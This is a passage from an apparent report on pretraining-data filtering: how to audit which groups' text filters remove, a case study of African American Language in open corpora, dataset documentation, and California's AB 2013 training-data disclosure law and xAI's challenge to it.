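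Engineers therefore seem to have considerable freedom over how a filter works and much less over the project's goal, its deadline and what it may release. Their choice of filter doesn't always change the outcome. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had been filtered differently but had almost the same political balance. Filtering is likely to have a greater effect on groups with little text online, because a single setting can remove much of it.

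### Choices made as policy

Some developers remove text because they have decided that a model shouldn't learn from it. The makers of TildeOpen filtered Russian-language pages by topic and gave their political reasons. Removing instructions for making weapons would be the same kind of choice, and Rathi and Radford tested a method for it, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that many developers acknowledge removing harmful text.

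Leading labs also choose pretraining text with a model's behavior in mind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the composition of the pretraining data among the improvements that made GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but doesn't explain what the company added or removed. OpenAI's training summary mentions keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known illegal files, without giving the keywords or thresholds.

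Anthropic discloses even less about its filters. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes the removal of illegal content in one sentence as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its methods for Claude Fable 5. Neither company's summary states who sets a threshold, who can overrule that person, or whether anyone checks which groups' text is removed.

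The summaries also don't show how much of this work the labs' own models do. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Anthropic's system card about limiting Claude's help with frontier model development, including building pretraining pipelines. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic evidently considers Claude useful for such work, but that doesn't show whether Claude writes the filters for Anthropic's own training data.

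### Whether the choices are unacknowledged

Engineers realise that they are making judgements. The C4 team, for example, left its word list unedited because its members knew that editing it would be a judgement. Critics often call engineers' influence on models unacknowledged, which is wrong if they mean that engineers are unaware of these judgements.

Zamir told Orr and Crawford that authors who are open about a dataset's limitations risk rejection, because reviewers copy the limitations into their reviews. An author who wants a paper accepted therefore has a reason to present a doubtful threshold as routine. Some text researchers, including the CuraWeb and FineWeb-Edu teams, are now more open about their choices.

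Companies don't disclose who makes the pipeline choices for the largest commercial models, or on what grounds. The engineers may discuss every threshold at length and record who approved it, but outsiders have no way to know.

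## Auditing whose text a pipeline removes

A team can measure whose text a filter removes. The team chooses groups and a way to recognise their text, then samples pages before any filtering. It runs the filters separately and then together, compares the removal rates, and has members of each group read some of the removed pages.

### Choosing groups and drawing the sample

The audited groups, such as speakers of a dialect or residents of a country, should include those the finished model will serve and those whose text earlier studies found at risk of removal. Auditors can recognise a group's text in several ways, each of which misses some of it.

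| What the auditor looks for | What it finds | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim" | Text about a group | Includes text by outsiders, some of it hostile |
| Statements on a site's "about" page | Text by a group | Misses sites that don't describe their owners |
| Dialect features, using a classifier | Text in a group's dialect | Misses members who write standard English |
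| Country endings such as ".uk" | Text from a country | Misses the many sites that use ".com" |

The same filter can treat text about a group very differently from text by its members, so an audit should state which kind it covers. Coverage also varies a lot with the method used to locate websites. Lucy and colleagues could place only 10% of their sites by the country ending of the web address, but 63% by place names on "about" pages.

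The sample has to come from before any filtering, including language identification. Stranisci and colleagues drew their main comparison from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so their percentages aren't removal rates. Sampling after language identification also hides losses. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's English corpus, reports that this step removed 61.7% of the crawled text by size. Most of that was presumably in other languages, but an auditor who starts with the remaining text can't check.

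A random sample will contain few pages from a small group. If 0.11% of pages are in a dialect, an auditor has to scan about 1.8 million pages to find 2,000 in that dialect. The comparison group can then be a random 2,000 of the other pages.

### Running the filters separately and together

The auditor first runs each filter alone on the whole sample to see what it would remove, then runs the real pipeline in order and records which step removes each page. The second run shows how modest losses compound across steps. In this invented example, each group starts with 10,000 pages.

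| Step | Group A passes | Group A pages left | Group B passes | Group B pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 95% | 9,500 | 85% | 8,500 |
| Deduplication | 90% | 8,550 | 90% | 7,650 |
| Quality classifier | 70% | 5,985 | 50% | 3,825 |
| Blocklist | 95% | 5,686 | 80% | 3,060 |

After all the steps, about 57% of group A's pages remain but only 31% of group B's, even though no single step looks extreme. If group B had supplied 10% of the raw pages and group A the rest, group B would make up 5.6% of the finished corpus.

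Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out the general rule for decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. The ratio between two groups' chances of getting through is the product of the ratios at each stage:

(0.85 ÷ 0.95) × (0.90 ÷ 0.90) × (0.50 ÷ 0.70) × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.54

A page from group B is therefore about half as likely to survive as a page from group A. Multiplying the pass rates is exact if each rate comes from the pages that survived the earlier steps. If the rates come from running each filter alone on the whole sample, multiplying them assumes that, within each group, a page's result on one filter doesn't change its chances on the others.

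Real filters can break this assumption in either direction. A blocklist and a toxicity classifier may both react to the same slur, in which case the second removes little that the first has missed. Filters may also remove entirely different pages. With the pass rates above, the possible outcomes are:

| How the filters overlap | Group A pages left | Group B pages left |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 70% | 50% |
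| Only as often as chance predicts | 57% | 31% |
| Not at all | 50% | 5% |

Group B's result is much less certain than group A's because group B loses more text at three of the four steps. An auditor who has only the removal rate for each step therefore knows least about the group that loses the most text.

Soldaini and colleagues ran into this problem with Dolma as a whole. They were surprised to find that its quality, toxicity and deduplication filters overlapped very little, so together the filters removed more text than the team could spare. A strict toxicity threshold would have removed 29% to 35% of the text and generally produced better models, but the team chose a looser one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Multiplying the share of text each filter keeps was probably a fair approximation for Dolma overall. However, the paper doesn't report the overlap by group, and the approximation could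 be less accurate for a dialect with many words that trigger several filters.

The order of the steps can matter too. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) showed in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that when decisions depend on who is left from the previous stage, even two stages can produce any degree of unfairness, and naive auditing can miss it. A quality filter that keeps the top 10% of the remaining pages makes this kind of decision, since whether it keeps a page depends on which other pages are left. Testing that filter alone on raw text would give the wrong removal rate.

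Steps that are each fair by their own standard can still add up to an unfair pipeline. In the hiring example from Bower and colleagues, an employer interviews people with good CVs, but some people who could do the job well never learned to write a good CV. Similarly, a language filter could pass every fully English page from both groups and still remove many good pages from the group that often mixes languages.

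### Telling a real gap from chance

Removal rates from a sample are estimates, so the auditor needs a margin of error for the gap between two groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pages sampled, then:

95% confidence interval ≈ (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter for the captioned pictures that developers use to train image generators. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture, and keeps the top 30% of pairs. In one test it kept 608 of 2,444 pictures that software had labelled as showing a woman (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 labelled as showing a man (27.6%). By the formula, the interval for this gap of 2.7 percentage points runs from 0.4 to 5.0 points, so the gap is probably real but might be tiny.

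With another labelling tool, the gap was 3.8 points. There were 42.1% more pictures labelled male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already scarce also lost a larger share of its pictures. The filter also passed fewer captions that mentioned LGBTQ identities. The study doesn't establish that the filter responds to gender or sexuality itself, because the labels come from software that makes mistakes, and the groups' pictures may come from websites that caption pictures differently.

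The simple formula is unreliable for very low removal rates. If a filter removes none of 50 pages, the same method applied to that one rate gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Stranisci and colleagues used, runs from 0% to 7.1% in that case.

Pages from one website tend to resemble each other, so 500 pages from five sites carry much less information than 500 pages from 500 sites. Confidence intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Auditors can account for it by repeatedly resampling whole websites instead of single pages and measuring how much the result varies. Stranisci and colleagues were comparing sentences, so they resampled whole documents.

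The other problem is the number of comparisons. An audit of five groups and eight filters makes 40 comparisons, and about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no filter favoured any group. The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports as real.

### Having members of the group read the pages

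A high removal rate for a group's text may mean that the filter is unfair or that much of that text in the crawl is spam. To find out, people from the group should read a sample of its removed pages mixed with pages the pipeline kept, without knowing which were removed. They should also check that each page belongs to the group, since the method used to identify the group's text may have been wrong.

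A small sample is enough to catch gross failures. *A Comparative Approach for Auditing Multilingual Phonetic Transcript Archives* (Samir, Emily and colleagues, 2025) found systematic errors in ten languages of a speech archive by checking 20 samples per language. Subtler problems need more reading. If one page in ten has a fault, someone who reads 20 random pages has a 12% chance of missing it, and someone who reads 50 has about a 0.5% chance.

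### African American Language in 12 corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest audit of one group's text. The team studied African American Language, a variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans use. Its grammar allows sentences such as "He at home", without "is". They compared it with White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and newspapers usually treat as standard.

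The team used a classifier trained on tweets to find the dialect in 12 open corpora. For the four largest, the team searched only a 250-gigabyte sample of each.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The dialect's share of RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, is 200 times its share of FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora draw on different crawls, so filtering may not explain all of the difference. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a better comparison because the second is a filtered version of the first. The educational filter reduced the dialect's share to about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb.

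C4's word list removed only 7.6% of all pages but 37% of the labelled documents, cutting their number from 447,032 to 280,604. Dropping "is" or "are" was the most common of the 17 dialect features the team counted in the unfiltered text, but it was much less common after filtering. Speakers from different regions and classes use these features to different degrees, so the list may have removed more text from some speakers than from others.

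Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models used as judges. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier had scored 0.8 or above, and an equal number with a similarly high score for White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the mainstream documents better on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal English.

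These are differences in average score, not removal rates. A filter may remove only the lowest-scoring 5% of pages, and two groups with different averages can have similar numbers of very low scores. An engineer who uses one of these filters would have to measure removals at the threshold the pipeline applies.

### When the classifier finds the wrong text

Deas and colleagues checked the classifier they used, a step many audits omit. Three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as the dialect.

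| Classifier's score for the dialect | C4 documents in this range | Texts in which readers found dialect features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. The top range has only 120 documents, so 23% is a rough figure, but the trend holds across the whole table. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Those words often appear in tweets by African Americans, so a page that contains little else gets a very high score. The readers also found other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole, which share some features with the dialect.

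Mistakes like these can distort a removal rate badly. If q is the share of labelled texts that are genuine, then:

measured removal rate = q × (rate for genuine texts) + (1 − q) × (rate for mislabelled texts)

Suppose 40% of the labelled texts are genuine and the rest are mislabelled, mostly spam. If a filter removes 20% of the genuine texts and 70% of the mislabelled ones, the audit will report a removal rate of 50%, two and a half times the true rate for genuine texts. If the filter instead removes mislabelled texts at a lower rate than genuine ones, the audit will understate the loss.

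This doubt applies to the result for the 16 filters, which relies on documents that scored 0.8 or above. In C4, fewer than a third of such documents had dialect features. The size of the dialect gap that Dodge and colleagues found in C4's word list is also uncertain, because they used the same classifier. The direction of the gap is more believable, since the list includes a reclaimed slur, but nobody has recalculated the gap using only texts that readers confirmed as dialect.

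An auditor can avoid the classifier by using text whose origin is known. Deas and colleagues ran the 16 filters on transcribed conversations with speakers of the dialect, on hip hop lyrics, and on tweets. Eleven filters favored the conversations over both the lyrics and the tweets. That is encouraging, but the team had no comparable conversations in mainstream English, so the test can't show whether the filters treat the spoken dialect fairly.

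### Why more text isn't always better

Much of the text that the classifier labels as African American Language is a poor guide to how people speak. This weakens the case for loosening the filters, which is the obvious remedy after an audit like this. Without its word list, C4 would gain about 166,000 documents with that label.

At least 12% of the labelled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics, as did nearly 15% in the version not filtered with the word list. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they differ from how people write when they ask a chatbot about a lease. A model that learns the dialect largely from songs may therefore misinterpret ordinary questions.

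Imitations are a more serious problem. Of the C4 texts in which readers found dialect features, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author. Others came from companies using the dialect for marketing, or from forum users exaggerating it. A model trained on such pages learns a caricature, and adding more of them raises the dialect's apparent share of the corpus without helping its speakers.

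The readers also judged 24.5% of the dialect texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes, and more in the version without the word list. This is weak evidence for keeping the list, because the three readers agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict. They agreed well on whether a text had dialect features (a kappa of 0.75) and on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). Readers can therefore check an auditor's labels quite reliably, but a question about harm needs more readers and a report of how their judgments differed.

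Understanding a dialect and writing in it are also separate goals. Deas and colleagues cite 2025 work by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, though those users still need the chatbot to understand them. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers in choosing the sources, and warn that collecting more of a community's text without its consent can endanger its privacy. A few thousand conversations that speakers have agreed to share may be more useful to a model builder than 166,000 pages of lyrics, spam and advertising.

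### Searching open corpora

An outsider can learn a lot about an open corpus without downloading it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a platform that counts a corpus's documents, sources, languages and duplicates, and searches it for phrases. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists other tools, including one for searching ROOTS, the corpus used to train the multilingual model BLOOM.

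The fastest tools sort the corpus alphabetically, as Lee and colleagues did to find repeated passages, and then look up phrases like words in a dictionary. *Infini-gram* (2024) demonstrates this on Dolma, counting how often a phrase occurs and retrieving documents that contain chosen combinations of phrases. Deas and colleagues used Infini-gram to match C4 against song lyrics.

The drawback is that the index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 44% of the text's size with a type of compressed index that biologists use for DNA. Its free website searches the Pile, DCLM and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, 46 terabytes in total. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes under half a second.

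The site covers both filtered and unfiltered text, so someone could compare how often "emergency contraception" appears in DCLM and in the raw crawls, relative to a neutral phrase such as "opening hours". A large difference would be a reason to look further. It wouldn't be a removal rate, because DCLM came out in 2024 and the raw crawls are from 2025, so DCLM can't have been filtered from them.

Exact search misses variant spellings, which makes dialect text harder to find. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that also finds phrases with similar, added or missing words. The tool searches the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in under 0.3 seconds. It measures similarity by how words are used in other text, so it may not recognise dialect spellings that were rare in that text.

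Other tools start from a model's answer. Given a response from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes about 4.5 seconds to find passages that match the model's training data word for word. The researchers warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The tool also can't trace an answer to a page that a filter removed, so it can't help explain what a model fails to say.

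An outsider needs the unfiltered pages and the filters to measure what a pipeline removes. Soldaini and colleagues released the software they used to build Dolma and estimate that one large rented server could process its 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days. A sample of a few million pages would take far less time, so a university group could repeat the audit.

### What outsiders can test when a corpus is closed

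Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because OpenAI and Meta have not released it. Outsiders can still test some things about such models, but not the things that matter most for an audit.

| Question | Open corpus, with raw pages and filters | Closed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Did a certain text survive filtering? | Yes, by searching | Only if the model can reproduce it |
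| What share of a group's pages did the filters remove? | Yes, by rerunning them | No |
| Would a similar filter remove the group's pages? | Yes | Yes, with a re-created filter |
| Is the model worse at the group's dialect? | Yes | Yes, by testing the model |
| Did a filter cause that weakness? | Yes, by training comparison models | No |

Text that a model reproduces is evidence of what its training data included, but not of what was left out. Soldaini and colleagues cite researchers who got GPT-4 to produce passages from copyrighted books, which suggests the books were in its training data. A model that can't reproduce the clinic's advice on contraception may have been trained on it once without memorising it.

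Re-created filters are useful but approximate. Lucy and colleagues limited their study to ten filters that developers had documented well enough to copy, noting that many descriptions are too vague. When Deas and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for Google's PaLM model, one of the book collections they needed was no longer available, so they substituted books from Project Gutenberg, most of which are old enough to be out of copyright. A classifier trained on those books as examples of good writing may score modern dialect differently from Google's classifier.

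The most direct approach is to test the model itself. An outsider can ask the same questions in African American Language and in mainstream English, in many wordings, and compare the answers. If the answers in the dialect are worse, that is a problem for users whatever the cause. But the cause could be a filter, a shortage of dialect text in the crawl, the mix of sources or post-training, and only the developer has the data to find out which.

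## Documenting and disclosing the choices

Anyone who wants to know why a pipeline removed a page has to find out which filter removed it, where the filter's rule came from and why the engineers chose it. For most corpora, those facts are scattered across papers, code and people's memories. Researchers have designed forms for recording them, and laws in California and the European Union now require companies to publish a small part of them.

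### Datasheets and data statements

The best-known way to document a dataset is with a datasheet, a structured document that accompanies the data. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief*, Gebru and colleagues based it loosely on the electronics industry's practice of supplying detailed information about each component. The datasheet has 57 questions in seven groups, from the dataset's purpose to its maintenance.

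Four of the questions concern cleaning. The makers state whether and how they cleaned, processed or labelled the data, whether they saved the raw version, whether others can get the software, and anything else worth adding. The form lists removing entries as an example of cleaning, so a full answer for a web corpus would describe every filter. The question about raw data matters most to an auditor, because an auditor with both versions can measure what a filter removed. Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild C4 without its word-list filter before they could measure what that filter removed.

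The form also covers whether the dataset represents the larger set it came from, and whether anything about its cleaning could later lead to unfair treatment of a group. But it has no question about why the makers chose a particular cleaning step, what else they considered or who decided. It does require a rationale for any recommended split of the data, such as into training and test sets, though for a web corpus the split matters much less than the cleaning.

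Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, are a similar form for language data. According to the Virginia brief, their categories include the reason for selecting the texts, the variety of language and the demographics of annotators. A data statement for C4 would have had to describe which kinds of English the corpus contained, and writing it honestly might have revealed how little African American English there was. The annotator category matters even for a web corpus, where most pages are never labelled, because people label the examples that train a toxicity classifier, and their judgements determine which pages it removes.

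The datasheet's designers spent about two years revising it with product teams and lawyers. They reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the form because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices while filling it in. By the end of 2021, several research groups had released datasets with datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were testing them in product teams. This uptake shows interest in the form but doesn't show how well people complete it.

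The designers also found that a datasheet is hard to complete after the dataset has been made. They wrote an example for a well-known set of film reviews that other researchers had compiled. They chose this set partly because it was so well documented, but they still had to mark some answers as unknown.

### A record for a single filter

A datasheet covers all the data cleaning in one section, but a builder would learn more from a short entry for each filter. An entry for C4's blocklist could contain the following facts, each with the account that made it public.

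| Field | Entry | Where it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Remove the whole page if it contains any listed word | Google's T5 paper, 2019 |
| Source | Shutterstock's public list of words to keep out of search suggestions, unedited | Shutterstock, 2012; Orr and Crawford, 2024 |
| Reason | Offensive text seemed unlikely to help with the model's tasks, and the team did not want to define obscenity | T5 paper, 2019; Orr and Crawford, 2024 |
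| Alternatives rejected | Editing the list | Orr and Crawford, 2024 |
| Preferred error | Losing harmless pages, judging by the rule | Not stated |
| Share removed | 7.6% of pages, 21% of tokens | Dodge and colleagues, 2021 |
| Groups checked | Dialects and words for identities, with the heaviest losses in African American English | Dodge and colleagues, 2021 |
| Person responsible | Unknown | Not stated |

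Google described the rule when it introduced the corpus. Outside researchers supplied most of the other facts over the next five years. The team's reluctance to define obscenity is probably the most revealing fact in the table, and it is public only because a team member agreed to an anonymous interview.

The C4 team could have written the first four rows on the day it adopted the list. The pipeline can calculate the share removed automatically by counting pages and tokens before and after the filter. Checking groups takes an audit like the one described earlier. A team without time for an audit can write "none", which at least warns the next user.

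The reason doesn't have to be impressive. "Copied from an earlier project, not tested" is useful because a later team can see that nobody has shown the setting works. The row for the preferred error is harder to fill in because the engineer has to make the judgement Rudner described. If the engineer writes "we would rather lose a health page than keep a pornographic one", colleagues have a specific choice they can disagree with.

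An entry like this would have been most useful to people who reused the filter. A team building a health assistant would have seen that Shutterstock wrote the list for a search box and that a single match removes a page. The team could then have guessed, without running the filter, what would happen to the clinic's advice on contraception.

### What open projects publish

Several open projects already publish parts of such a record, usually in a research paper.

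| Field | An example |
|---|---|
| Rule | *Fietje* prints its full word list and admits that some of the words are ambiguous |
| Reason | *TildeOpen LLM* gives its political grounds for filtering Russian-language pages by topic |
| Alternatives rejected | Penedo and colleagues left out C4's punctuation rule because it would have cost about 30% of FineWeb's tokens |
| Preferred error | *Alignment Pretraining* accepted many wrong removals in order to catch nearly all text about AI |
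| Share removed | Li and colleagues give the number of pages left after each stage of CuraWeb |
| Groups checked | Native speakers labelled documents from before and after *FineWeb2*'s word-list check in three languages |

The CuraWeb paper, which gives a reason for each changed threshold, comes closest to a full log of settings. Outsiders can rerun Dolma's released filters instead of trusting a description.

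Outside researchers have done most of the checks on how datasets represent different groups of people, including Dodge and colleagues for C4 and Deas and colleagues for 12 open corpora. It is also hard to find out who approved a setting, because a paper normally lists everyone who worked on the project without identifying who chose, for example, a filter's word list.

Commercial developers used to publish more about their training data. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's quality filter in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it. Its 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra is not detailed enough for that. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* attributes the industry's growing secrecy to competition and a wish to avoid liability.

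### California's disclosure law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, covering at least 12 topics. The law applies to free and paid systems that came out in 2022 or later and are available to Californians. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

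The ninth topic, the one relevant to filters, requires developers to disclose "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and the intended purpose of that work in relation to the AI system. The requirement appears in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, as reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

An earlier version of the bill required more. *AB 2013* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that April, lists that version's provisions.

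| Topic | Draft of April 2024 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| What developers describe | Each dataset | The datasets together, in a high-level summary |
| Size | The number of data points, with estimates for changing datasets | The same, but general ranges are enough |
| Kinds of data | A definition of each category, with formats and sample values | The types of labels, or general characteristics |
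| Cleaning | A description of any cleaning, and its purpose | Whether there was any cleaning, and its purpose |

The committee's staff proposed the phrase "high-level summary" because they worried that a competitor could combine many harmless details to work out exactly which data a developer had used. An earlier version of the bill also required developers to describe any data cleaning, but the final law requires them only to state whether any took place. The datasheet's designers had made the opposite change, rewording yes-or-no questions to ask for descriptions.

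Under the final wording, a developer that had used C4's blocklist could arguably comply by writing that it removed offensive pages to make its model more useful. It would not have to name the list, mention that one word was enough to remove a page, or report that a fifth of the text was removed. The state might still demand more, because the law introduces the 12 topics with "including, but not limited to".

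Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, foresaw part of this problem. It told the committee that the right format depended on the readers, because engineers could use a technical disclosure as a check on developers but most other people would find it useless. The law prescribes no format, and many of the summaries that followed serve neither audience well.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty. The committee expected the state to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance on how much detail a summary needs nor started any enforcement. California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, according to *Can California force AI companies to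 reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### What companies have posted

OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems together and groups their data by broad source, such as public material, partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing gets at most a source and a time period to check, as Popular AI puts it. Sokhansanj calls both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures general, "OpenAI's particularly so".

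The European Union's AI Act also requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content, a requirement the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. If set out like the entry for C4's blocklist, the OpenAI summary discussed earlier would fill only part of the row for the filtering rule, because it names types of filter but not their settings. Anthropic's summary gives even less detail. Neither company reports the share of text removed or any check on whose text was removed.

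Other companies write in much the same way. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes documents in which Google and Mistral, a French AI company, describe their data. Mistral lists public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and conversations with its products. Google's list is longer but contains similar categories. These descriptions would fit almost any large language model, so readers can't use them to tell two models apart.

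Orr, who interviewed the 18 dataset creators with Crawford, makes a related complaint in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that the California disclosures give no way to compare how different datasets might affect particular populations. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition found that the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire data and what characteristics the data has. That edition came out before California's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce the European rule, so it can't show whether either has helped.

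Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. Orr points out that copyright holders are suing AI developers over training data. A detailed list of sources could help the copyright holders, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer a short one.

### The challenge from xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It then requested a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. The law stays in force until the court rules.

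xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out three constitutional objections. According to the first, the law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation. The company claims secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. Its cleaning method is valuable, it argues, because it "highlights what data xAI believes best improves its model's capabilities". In its reply on appeal, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

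The judge found this too abstract. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and never alleged there that its own cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). In the order, the judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The company can still present specific evidence if the case continues, so the judge has not ruled out that a cleaning method could be a trade secret.

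The second objection is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. If they apply strict scrutiny, as xAI wants, California must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The test for commercial speech is easier to meet, requiring a substantial interest and a law no broader than necessary to serve it. Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but did not find it likely, as an injunction requires.

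California makes the same argument on appeal, calling the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has filed a brief supporting the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

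Part of the free-speech argument is about values. According to xAI, the state wants to expose biased data to influence the views that models express. The motion calls datasets "the knowledge base that AI models use to reach conclusions". Judge Bernal disagreed about the law's purpose, noting that the phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law or a legislator. On appeal, however, the state argues that the summaries help people see where a model's biases might come from.

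Both sides expect the summaries to reveal more than they can. There is little evidence that ordinary filtering affects a model's opinions, and nobody could estimate such an effect from a statement that the developer used public internet text and cleaned it. A reader looking for bias in the data would need to know what the filters removed, and the law doesn't clearly require anyone to publish that.

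The third objection is vagueness. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", or say how general a high-level summary may be. Judge Bernal was unpersuaded because xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. The concern about the open-ended list of topics is harder to dismiss. At the hearing in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand more information would end.

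All three objections rest on a practical claim that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors would study its data. Judge Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the data. But xAI has a point, because tests of a finished model can reveal some problems that a data summary never would, such as a poor grasp of a dialect. The tests would not identify the filter responsible, though, which a developer would need to know to fix the weakness and a regulator would need to know to decide whether the developer was careless.

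The strength of xAI's trade-secret claim also depends on how much detail California's law requires. Sokhansanj argues that xAI has little to lose by posting a disclosure if one like OpenAI's is enough. The claim becomes stronger if the state demands enough detail to be useful to researchers. So the state can defend the law most easily under the interpretation that gives the public the least information.

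Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad free-speech ruling in this case could nullify other AI disclosure requirements. Sokhansanj adds that the same reasoning could apply to financial, environmental and safety disclosures. The Ninth Circuit is only deciding whether to grant temporary relief, but how it classifies the summaries would guide later cases.

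### Whether to disclose reasons

Orr's main objection is that even a complete inventory of a dataset would leave out the reasons for choosing its contents, which people need to challenge a developer. Those reasons determine whose text gets in and whose interests count. Orr's examples include the companies' own web crawlers. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI decide which pages to collect first, and research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked English sites run by institutions.

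AB 2013 does require reasons of a kind, so this criticism isn't quite fair to its text. Developers must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and what they intended their cleaning to achieve. But Orr is right that in practice such answers explain little. Nearly every filter in a pipeline is meant "to improve quality", and saying so doesn't explain why FineWeb-Edu's threshold was 3 out of 5, or why its standard of quality was schoolroom writing.

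Orr also argues that engineers make choices by trial and error, often in a hurry, and later document them as an orderly series of steps. A reader then can't tell that the choices might have gone differently. The C4 paper, for example, presents the blocklist as one step among several, but the interview shows that the team considered the filter crude and lacked the time or desire to write a better one.

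Recording the reason for each choice the same day would help, though engineers can give a reason without saying much, as the AI agents that Kang and colleagues studied often did in their notes. An entry is harder to fake if engineers have to name the alternative they tried and the result.

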